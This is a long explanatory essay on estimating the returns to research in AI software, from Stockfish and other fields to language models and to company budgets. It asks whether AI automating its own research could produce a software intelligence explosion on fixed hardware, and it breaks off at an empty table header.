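Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to American productivity data for 1948 to 2014. The best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, which gives an r of about 0.25. The standard errors of λ and β are 0.82 and 2.51, obtained by refitting the model to 100 randomly resampled versions of the data. In six of these, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. These cases made r so unstable that its standard error was 17.4. When they kept only the cases with a positive λ, the standard error of r fell to 0.056. The estimate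 for the American economy is therefore precise only if we assume that research effort speeds up progress.

Much better data exist for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. Its developers measure the playing strength of successive versions and know how much strength the program gains from a faster computer. Erdil and colleagues used this relation to convert playing strength into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of A. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the volunteer computer network that tests proposed changes. This gave them 255 data points for efficiency and a daily record of effort that did not simply rise in parallel with efficiency.

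The fit gives λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, with standard errors of 0.079 and 0.066. The ratio r is 0.825, usually rounded to 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little over one standard error below the threshold of one, so the data do not rule out a value above it. Taken at face value, the estimates mean that if chess programs did all the research on themselves with fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before.

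The naive method would have put r at about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. According to the fitted law, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The rest of the efficiency growth came from easier improvements made while the project was young, and it would fade even if testing kept expanding at the same rate.

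### The jump of 2020

In 2020 Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. In a model with bell-curve randomness, a jump this large is practically impossible, so the fitting procedure may distort λ and β, which are unrelated to the jump, to accommodate it. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions that allows occasional large upward jumps. Even so, simulations of the fitted model rarely produce a jump like the one in 2020.

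The jump also affected how Erdil and colleagues checked their model. They fitted one version in which effort matters and one in which it has no effect to the first 80% of the data, then compared how well the two predicted the rest. They chose 80% so that the jump would fall in the part used for fitting. With an earlier cut, both versions would have predicted smooth progress, and the result would have depended on which one happened to give the jump a higher probability. With the 80% cut, the version in which effort matters gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the other did. They call this only a slight advantage.

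The estimates also depend on how random variation in progress is assumed to grow with effort. Suppose volunteers run four times as many tests in a month, and take λ as one for simplicity. If each test succeeds or fails independently, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the random variation in progress only doubles. If all the tests in a month share the same luck, perhaps because they all explore one promising idea, the variation quadruples. The average relation between effort and progress is the same in both cases, but the fitting procedure gives noisy periods less weight, so the estimates differ. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially changes λ, β and r, and that theory gives little guidance on which assumption to use. The standard error of 0.15 comes from refitting a single noise model, so the true uncertainty about r is larger.

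### Estimates from a single growth rate

Most software has no data series like Stockfish's, but the fourth method, Bayesian updating, can still produce an estimate. The researcher starts with a prior, a range of values they consider plausible before looking at the data, and then gives more weight to the values that make the data more probable. Erdil and colleagues chose a very wide prior, with a 90% chance that r lies between 0.03 and 37.5. They updated it for four kinds of software, using one average growth rate for each. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

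The four fields are computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints), and SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true). The table lists them alongside the two cases with better data.

| Field | Data on A | Measure of effort | Naive r | Estimated r | Uncertainty |
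|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 66 yearly changes, 1948–2014 | research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 if λ is positive |
| Stockfish | 255 data points | tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
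| SAT solvers | doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. All four central estimates exceed one, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and that result is weakly supported. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual pace of Moore's law with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The naive estimates imply that the number of authors grew by about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 7% for linear programming, so nearly all of the difference between the two fields comes from the figures for A. If SAT solvers had doubled in efficiency every four years, the naive estimate would be about 2.1.

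The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning are also, unsurprisingly, close to the naive ones. A single growth rate cannot show whether a field was in balanced growth, so the answer depends on what the prior assumes, and Erdil and colleagues chose a prior that made balanced growth typical. They warn that this choice significantly affects the results, and that one data point is not enough to test whether the model fits. The intervals describe the uncertainty about r if the Jones law, the prior and the author counts are all suitable.

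Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked, gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are best, and treats the result as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion. Another advantage of chess is that its A measures how much computation a finished program needs, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The vision figures measure the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a program needs to learn. However, Stockfish is a single program with a narrow purpose, and research on it may not resemble research on general AI. Epoch AI also points out that hardware was improving rapidly while all these programs improved. If faster computers made better algorithms easier to find, part of the measured return to research was a return to hardware, and r would be lower in a loop that runs on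 a fixed supply of chips.

### When effort seems to have no effect

An estimate of r assumes that the chosen measure of effort influences progress. Erdil and colleagues tested this by comparing each fitted model with one in which λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect on A. They could reject the zero-λ model for Stockfish, because a difference in fit this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time if effort had no effect. For American productivity the figure was 13%, too high to reject that model by the usual standards. They write that in practice there may be no available measure of effort that significantly improves the fit.

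The estimate of λ for the American economy is 1.33, but the data are compatible with values from zero to nearly three, because research effort rose so smoothly that a simple trend over time predicts productivity about as well. This does not show that research is useless, but the belief that more researchers caused the growth has to come from outside the data. The test also cannot help to choose between measures of effort, such as the number of people who work on leading chess programs and the number who study game-playing programs anywhere. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, so using it gives a lower r.

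Machine learning shows the same ambiguity. What's New Under the Sun describes a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, who also co-wrote the Stockfish estimate, that compared progress on standard tests with the number of authors in each area. In computer vision, the number of authors rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up. Improvements may have become harder to find just as fast as researchers joined the field, or the number of authors may have had little effect on progress.

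For chips, these two readings lead to opposite forecasts. The Jones law reproduces steady growth of 0.35 log points a year with either λ = 1 and β = 0.19 or both parameters at zero. A feedback loop with the first set of values would accelerate very rapidly, while with both at zero, a million additional AI researchers would change nothing. Hardly anyone believes the second reading, and common sense about how engineers work is a fair reason to reject it. Rejecting it from the data would require a period in which effort changed sharply for reasons unrelated to how promising the research looked. Even Stockfish does not quite provide that, since volunteers may run more tests when they expect to find improvements. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence on the number of tests that would correct for this, but did not find a suitable one.

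## What values have been estimated for AI software?

Erdil and colleagues did not study language models, which are the systems most likely to automate AI research. Several people have since tried to estimate values for them. Some adjusted values estimated for other software, and some used the staff and computing budgets of AI companies. Their central values for past research range from just under 1 to about 4. Adjusting for the lack of hardware growth in a software-only loop lowers these to between about 0.3 and 2.

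### Extending the results for other software

The fullest argument that r exceeds one is a March 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They first looked at how fast efficiency had improved. It doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota 2, though the translation and game figures were rough and covered short periods. For language models, they used an estimate that training efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

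Forethought's argument relies less on the six-month figure than one might expect, because Forethought had no matching estimate for the growth of research effort on language models. It takes most of its values of r from Erdil and colleagues' estimates for other fields. The estimate for computer vision is 1.4, based on growth of 0.92 log points a year in efficiency and about 0.64 in the number of authors. The estimate for reinforcement learning is 1.6, based on growth of about 0.76 and 0.46 respectively. Eth and Davidson consider the values for chess, linear programming and SAT solvers less relevant because those programs mostly did not use deep learning, the technique behind language models. For language models, they could report only that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggested an r at least as high as for computer vision.

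The vision figures measure the efficiency of training a system, not of running it, but the difference is probably small. OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency doubled every 15 months.

Forethought added its own estimate, for algorithms of every kind. A survey of algorithm families had found a median improvement of 28% a year on very large problems. Eth and Davidson estimated growth in research effort from American figures for 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs grew about 12-fold and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They advise particular caution with this estimate, which is warranted because most programmers do not work on better algorithms and because the median depends heavily on which families were surveyed. Close to half of them had barely improved,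 so including a few more like those would have brought the median, and therefore r, close to zero.

### Adjustments up and down

Two upward adjustments follow, each of up to a factor of two. The first accounts for improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. These multiply the gains from better training algorithms. The AI company Anthropic had informally estimated that they were equivalent to a 3-fold increase in training compute each year, compared with 2.8-fold for training algorithms. Together, the two give 2.13 log points a year instead of 1.03, which is why the adjustment is up to a factor of two.

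There is some evidence for this adjustment, but it is one company's informal figure for language models, applied to an r estimated mainly from computer vision. The adjustment also assumes that counting the people who do this later work does not raise the growth rate of research effort. If counting them raised that rate by half, r would rise by only about 40%.

The other upward adjustment is for new capabilities. Forethought counts a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the output of AI researchers as much as running twice as many copies would. It argues that efficiency figures miss much of the gain from new capabilities. For example, ChatGPT was far more useful than its underlying model but cost about the same to run. This is a good reason to adjust upwards, but the factor of two is a judgement.

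After these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r is about 1 to 4. Applying both factors in full to the vision value would give 5.6, which is above that range, so Eth and Davidson must have discounted either the factors or the starting value.

They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because a software-only loop would run on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers could no longer find the easy improvements at scales nobody had reached before, and they would run fewer experiments. These reasons are also sensible, but the factor of two doesn't come from any data set. Having to train each new generation of AI would leave r unchanged, but Davidson's toy model suggests it would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

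The data and the upward adjustments support an r above 1 for past research, in which hardware kept growing. For the loop itself, halving the range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 lowers its geometric midpoint from 2 to 1, so Forethought's range is evenly balanced around the threshold. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware at between 30% and 60%.

### A value for language models

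Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill published an estimate for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers that OpenAlex, a public database of academic publications, labelled as both natural language processing and deep learning. Counting papers instead of authors gives more weight to researchers who publish more. They had one average efficiency growth rate per field, so they used the same Bayesian method and wide prior as Erdil and colleagues.

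For language models, the central estimate of r is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. At 1.89, doubling research effort would eventually make language models 3.7 times as efficient. For computer vision, the estimate is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Erdil and colleagues had found 1.44 for vision by counting authors, so the choice between two quite similar measures of effort appears to change the estimate by more than a tenth.

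Ho and Whitfill do not treat an interval entirely above one as strong evidence, and most of their article explains why.

Much of Ho and Whitfill's concern is about research effort that the count misses. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and that idea owes a lot to vision research. The count for language models excludes vision papers, but including all of them would add a lot of irrelevant work. The effect on r depends on how fast the missing effort grew. If it grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill suspect this is the case for academic research, which a count of company effort leaves out.

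The estimate based on the paper count could easily be too high. If efficiency tripled each year, an r of 1.89 implies that the number of papers grew by roughly 0.6 log points a year. AI companies were nearly doubling their staff each year, which is about 0.7 log points, and their computing power was growing even faster. Much of their work never appears in a paper, so a fuller count of research effort would probably show faster growth and give a lower r.

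The efficiency data are no better, because a single average cannot show whether progress sped up. Ho and Whitfill think it may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fitted parameters also look wrong individually. The estimates of λ are above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The hope is that the ratio λ/β is still about right.

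Ho and Whitfill's last worry is the Jones law itself. Economists developed it for settings where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but people now apply it to a loop in which research effort might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The law also does not specify how thinking and experiments combine. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of a model to data from four AI companies, and the two versions gave different results on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of the existing data will not help much, and that experiments would be a better use of effort.

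### Estimates from company budgets

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort directly, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. If efficiency grew at a constant rate, r is the growth of efficiency divided by a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_K is the growth of computing power, g_L the growth of staff, and ε the elasticity of research effort with respect to computing power. Their values are 1.1 log points a year for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. They inferred ε from spending, because in a competitive market a company should spend on each input in proportion to its elasticity. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, which makes the computing share 59%. With adjustments for equity and for staff who do no research,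 it is about 75%, and they took the average, 0.67. The result is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is half the value from the paper count, even though both estimates cover the same technology and use nearly the same growth in efficiency. Almost all of the difference comes from the assumed growth rate of research effort.

The weight ε matters even more when the supply of chips is fixed. Suppose research effort follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which 1% more of one input always raises output by the same percentage, even if the other input is fixed. With ε at two thirds, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by a third of 1%, so r has to exceed 3 for a self-sustaining acceleration. None of the central values is close to 3, and the upper end of the interval for language models is only just above it. Ho and Whitfill express the same result by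 dividing every estimate by three, which puts them all below one. If progress needs both inputs and neither can replace the other, no value of r is high enough.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar calculation in an online discussion in early 2025. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year and computing power 4-fold. The labour force, adjusted for quality, doubled each year, which he counted as a 1.6-fold increase because some of the work overlaps. He judged from guesses and some poll questions that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which makes ε about 0.4.

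The first version of the calculation contained a mistake. Greenblatt divided yearly growth factors where he should have divided growth rates, so the answer would have changed if he had measured growth over six months instead of a year. A commenter redid it with the same inputs:

r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

With computing power fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows, which gives 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. This is slightly below the threshold. Greenblatt's original version gave a value above it, but he accepted the correction.

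Small changes to the inputs change this result considerably. It would rise from 0.9 to 0.99 if efficiency grew 4-fold a year, and fall to 0.72 if having a tenth of the computing power slowed researchers 3-fold instead of 2.5-fold. The choice of ε also explains much of the gap between Greenblatt's estimate and Ho and Whitfill's. With Greenblatt's ε of 0.4, Ho and Whitfill's figures would give 0.64 on fixed hardware, twice the 0.32 they imply with an ε of 0.67.

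Davidson replied with a more important argument than any of these. He thought that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency yields about two doublings of AI research labour, because better training algorithms make models smarter as well as cheaper. Greenblatt had assumed about one doubling, but he largely accepted the point, which raised the estimate from 0.9 to 1.8.

Davidson also questioned whether computing power for experiments had really grown. The largest models grew about as fast as the total supply of chips, so the number of experiments companies could run at near full scale hardly changed. If only those experiments matter, all the progress must have come from growth in labour, and Greenblatt's original inputs give 2.7 instead of 0.9. But Davidson doubted that small experiments are worthless, and he thought computing power would become a tighter limit once AI labour was abundant. After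 the exchange, Greenblatt raised his probability that a large software-only acceleration is feasible from about 50% to about 60%.

In the same discussion, Davidson gave his own estimate for the moment when AI takes over all the research. He started from the vision value of 1.4, doubled it for capabilities and raised it again for improvements after training, to reach about 4. He then lowered it to 3 because experiments would get no more computing power, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware would stop growing, and to 1.2 because returns probably get worse as software improves. The step from 3 to 1.7 has the clearest basis in measurement, since it is the ratio between two published doubling times for efficiency in image recognition, 9 months and 16 months.

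Davidson's final range was 0.4 to 3.6, which also appears in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, his 2025 paper with Tom Houlden. One reader worried that the paper's formal presentation would lead people to think such parameters constrain the forecast. The worry is reasonable, although the uncertainty is easy to see in a range that runs from well below one to well above it.

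### Why agreement between the estimates is weak evidence

The table lists the estimates, except those for SAT solvers and linear programming. The last column shows each value adjusted for fixed computing power, to be compared with a threshold of one. A dash means there is no estimate.

| Source | Field | Period | Measure of effort | Central r | Range | With hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
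| Erdil and colleagues | Chess (Stockfish) | from 2013 | tests per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 2012–2022 | authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | – |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general | 1970–2014 | programmers and graduates | about 4 | – | – |
| Forethought | AI software | several | judgement from other fields | – | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
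| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | from 2012 | papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | from 2012 | papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 2022–2025 | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | – | 0.32 |
| Greenblatt, corrected | Language models | early 2020s | company labour and computing power | 1.5 | – | 0.9, or 1.8 if smarter models count |
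| Davidson's reply | Vision, adjusted | 2012–2022 | authors | about 4 | – | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |

Most of the central values for past research are above one, but these estimates are not fully independent. Ho co-wrote two of the sources, Davidson was involved in two others, and the sources share data.

Erdil and colleagues based their vision value on one measurement of progress in computer vision, a doubling of efficiency every 9 months. Forethought gave that value more weight than those for other fields, and Davidson's reply started from it. Ho and Whitfill also relied on existing estimates of progress in vision. OpenAI's doubling time of 16 months comes from tracking the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which is closer to the definition of A. If 16 months replaced 9 and growth in effort stayed the same, the value of 1.44 would fall to about 0.8 and the value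 of 1.26 to about 0.7. This change would move every vision estimate in the table from above the threshold to below it, except Davidson's, which already includes the change.

The estimates for language models have a similar weakness. They all assume that efficiency grew roughly three- to fourfold a year, so an error in that figure would shift them all in the same direction. Whitfill (2025) points out a possible source of error in the best-known study behind that figure. If companies use more computing power on a model when they already know its algorithms are good, the statistical method can fail to separate the effect of the algorithms from the effect of the computing power.

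Every estimate also relies on the Jones law, and all except the one for chess use a ratio of average growth rates. Only chess has enough data to check this ratio against a full fit, and the ratio gave 2.4, far above the fit's 0.83. The same proportional correction would reduce the language-model value from 1.89 to about 0.65. The true correction is probably smaller, because research effort on language models has grown much faster than testing on Stockfish did, but a single average growth rate is not enough to determine how much smaller.

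## How is progress in AI software measured, and how much does the choice matter?

Every estimate of r needs a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can see how well a model performs, and sometimes how much computing power its developer used to train it. They estimate how much of its improvement over older models came from extra computing power, and attribute the rest to better software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to total factor productivity, which economists also calculate as an unexplained remainder.

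Suppose a company trains a model with one unit of computing power in 2022 and a better model with 16 units in 2024. To find the growth of A, a researcher must estimate how much computing power the 2022 methods would have needed to match the 2024 model. If the answer is 144 units, A rose ninefold, or 1.10 log points a year. If it is 64 units, A rose fourfold, or 0.69 log points a year. Nobody trained a model with the 2022 methods at either size, so the researcher has to use a scaling law, an equation fitted to existing models that predicts performance from computing power. Any error in that equation leads to an error in A.

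### Comparing models that already exist

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of its training data and its date. According to the fit, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This rate equals 0.99 log points a year, or a factor of 2.7. They also estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about a sevenfold gain in computing power over earlier designs, or nearly two years of progress at the usual pace.

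In the equation, software quality depends only on the date, which amounts to assuming that all developers in a given month have equally good methods. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Whitfill's objection, that the best algorithms tend to get the most computing power, follows from the same weakness. Ho accepts that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

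Another method needs fewer assumptions. The researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fits a line through them. However, there are usually only a handful of such models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, every year.

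The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found growth of 16- to 60-fold a year. "Catch-up" means that the method measures how little computing power developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. One way to reduce that amount is distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took only 3% of the computing power to train, not counting what was used to train BERT itself. Distillation could help a feedback loop by making AI systems that do research cheaper to run, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the one it copies.

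Other statistical estimates are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3.5-fold a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same estimate as 1.27 log points, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 3.61. Ho's best guess in 2026 was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, it includes post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training. That part of the guess is based on hardly any data, because developers publish so little about the computing power they use for post-training.

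Ho was uneasy about the implications of a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that.

### The price of running a model

All these estimates concern training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on how efficient inference is. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated progress in inference from prices. It multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, and measured how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting the whole cost matters because reasoning models produce so many tokens that they can be expensive to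 use even when each token is cheap.

Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and because competition reduces profit margins. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues used models with openly available weights. Anyone can host these models, so they should sell for close to what they cost to run. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. They divided this by 1.43 to remove the fall in hardware costs, which leaves a 3.22-fold fall a year, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval from 1.54- to 6.75-fold.

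That result depends heavily on which models they included. It uses 35 observations of models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all 72 observations of open models, the yearly factor is 0.85, which would mean software became less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed. That seems reasonable, and a feedback loop would use the best models available anyway. Still, the estimate of 3.22 describes a small group of models chosen for being cheap and good at one test.

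Prices also fell much faster for the highest range of scores (31-fold a year) than for the lowest (1.7-fold a year). These figures include closed models and are not adjusted for hardware. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model at the time rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Each year, a company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run many more copies of the previous year's best model, but fewer copies of the current best model.

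*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, notes that three well-known figures closely agree. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for training halves about every 8 months, *The Price of Progress* implies a halving time of about 7.5 months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a rate in 2025 that implies 6 months. This agreement is weak evidence because the first figure describes training over a decade, the second describes running costs over 19 months, and the third is a guess. Training and running efficiency could easily grow at different rates.

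### Training the old designs again

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also did not simply multiply when combined. Multiplying the separate gains between the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, and the modern version gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total was less than a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues.

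Training the models at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widens as models grow because the two designs follow scaling laws with different slopes. Extrapolating these laws to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

At the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues break the total down as follows:

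- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers worked out in 2022, contributes 3.7. It too matters more for larger models.
- Everything else contributes about 2.6, and this part is roughly the same at every scale.

Together these make a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, including a factor of 2,700 from scale-dependent changes. In both versions, changes that help equally at every scale account for a factor of about 2.6, which is only 0.09 log points a year over 11 years.

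The large estimates come from extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The biggest model tested had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, whereas compute budgets in 2023 were around 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their result is sensitive to the slope for LSTMs, and that different settings might make LSTMs scale better. Scale may also matter more than they estimated. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which grew with the size of the training run.

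Scale dependence also makes the growth rate depend on the baseline. For example, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models get larger. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer, the same series would show no growth relative to that transformer. Both calculations are correct, so a company could measure rapid progress against an old design for years by building larger models, without inventing anything.

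### How much of it is data?

Another possible answer to Ho's puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 is that developers have mainly become better at choosing what to train on, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to take text from the web more or less as they found it, but now they filter it heavily and add synthetic text, written by other models, that targets the skills they want. Millidge suspects that Llama 2, a model from 2023, would still easily beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so a model that gives up such knowledge for something useful looks more efficient.

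Millidge also cites AI companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers. This shows how much the developers want better data, but not how much computing power it saves them.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At a training budget of 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the two separate savings would give 44-fold, so here too, combining improvements measured separately exaggerates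 the total.

These results support Millidge for small models, but it is less clear that they hold for large ones. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so careful selection of training text helps it a lot. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also mention that methods which make very large training runs possible have little measurable effect in an experiment like theirs. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and left out synthetic data, which is one of Millidge's main examples. Their growth rate of 0.45 log points a year is therefore probably too low for frontier companies.

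If most progress comes from better data, the effect on a feedback loop depends on the source of that data. Most of the collections in the experiment are selected from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains. However, Patel and Han report a comment by Greenblatt that automated researchers could do this kind of work well, because they can try out a data set and see whether the model improves. AI systems might also build the practice tasks that developers now use in post-training. But companies buy some data from human experts, and more AI labour does not automatically supply that research input.

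### What happens when hardware stops growing

With a fixed stock of chips, the part of past progress that depended on larger training runs might not continue. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two toy laws, in which C is capability and T is training compute:

C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

The first is the usual assumption and is the same as effective compute in Davidson's 2023 report. In the second, min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them.

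Suppose that training compute grows until T = 100 and then stops, at a time when A is 50. In this example, T has always been larger than A. Both laws then give the same capability for every year so far, and no amount of past data could tell them apart. They differ only in what happens next:

| A, with T fixed at 100 | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
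| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Under the second law, capability doubles once and then stays at T², or 10,000. Researchers could keep inventing algorithms that would be excellent on larger computers, but their AI systems would not improve. The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency falls from one to zero, so the acceleration stops however high r is.

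Cunningham and colleagues offer the second law as an extreme case. They consider the first refuted for past progress, and the small-scale experiments are good evidence for that, since the slopes of transformers and LSTMs differ within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The truth probably lies between the two laws. Using the earlier version of the results, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, as training runs grew, with the 155-fold gain that the same inventions would have achieved at a constant 10^18 operations. With fixed hardware, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of about every 7, which is roughly half the pace. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from one invention, the transformer.

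The main reply is that researchers found methods that work at large scale because they were looking for them. While computing power was growing fast, a company had good reason to search for algorithms that would work well in its next, larger training run. It had no reason to search for algorithms that needed far more computing power than anyone would soon have, and it could not have tested them. Economists call this directed technical change. If computing power stopped growing, researchers (human or AI) could turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups with few chips already do. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration might still be possible this way.

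This reply is plausible, but no measurements support it yet. The history of methods for large scales does not show how many good methods for a fixed scale people would have found if they had looked for them. University groups have been looking for years, though with far less labour than a company full of AI researchers would have.

Scale dependence can even be an argument for an explosion. Forethought suggests thinking of algorithms as coming in pools, each of which becomes useful only above a certain amount of computing power. Past progress is then weak evidence about the pools that nobody has reached. If AI took over research just after a large expansion of hardware, it might find many improvements that had never been worth looking for. Ho adds a reason not to attribute all progress to scale. In the year before the essay, capabilities improved although training compute grew little, and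 better data seems a more likely explanation for that than old algorithms working better at larger scales.

### What the choice does to r

Using the same growth rate of research effort for every estimate shows how much the choice of software measure matters. Staff numbers at leading AI companies suggest a rate of about 0.86 log points a year. The naive method divides each growth rate of A by 0.86, which gives the following values.

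| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Log points per year | r | Range of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
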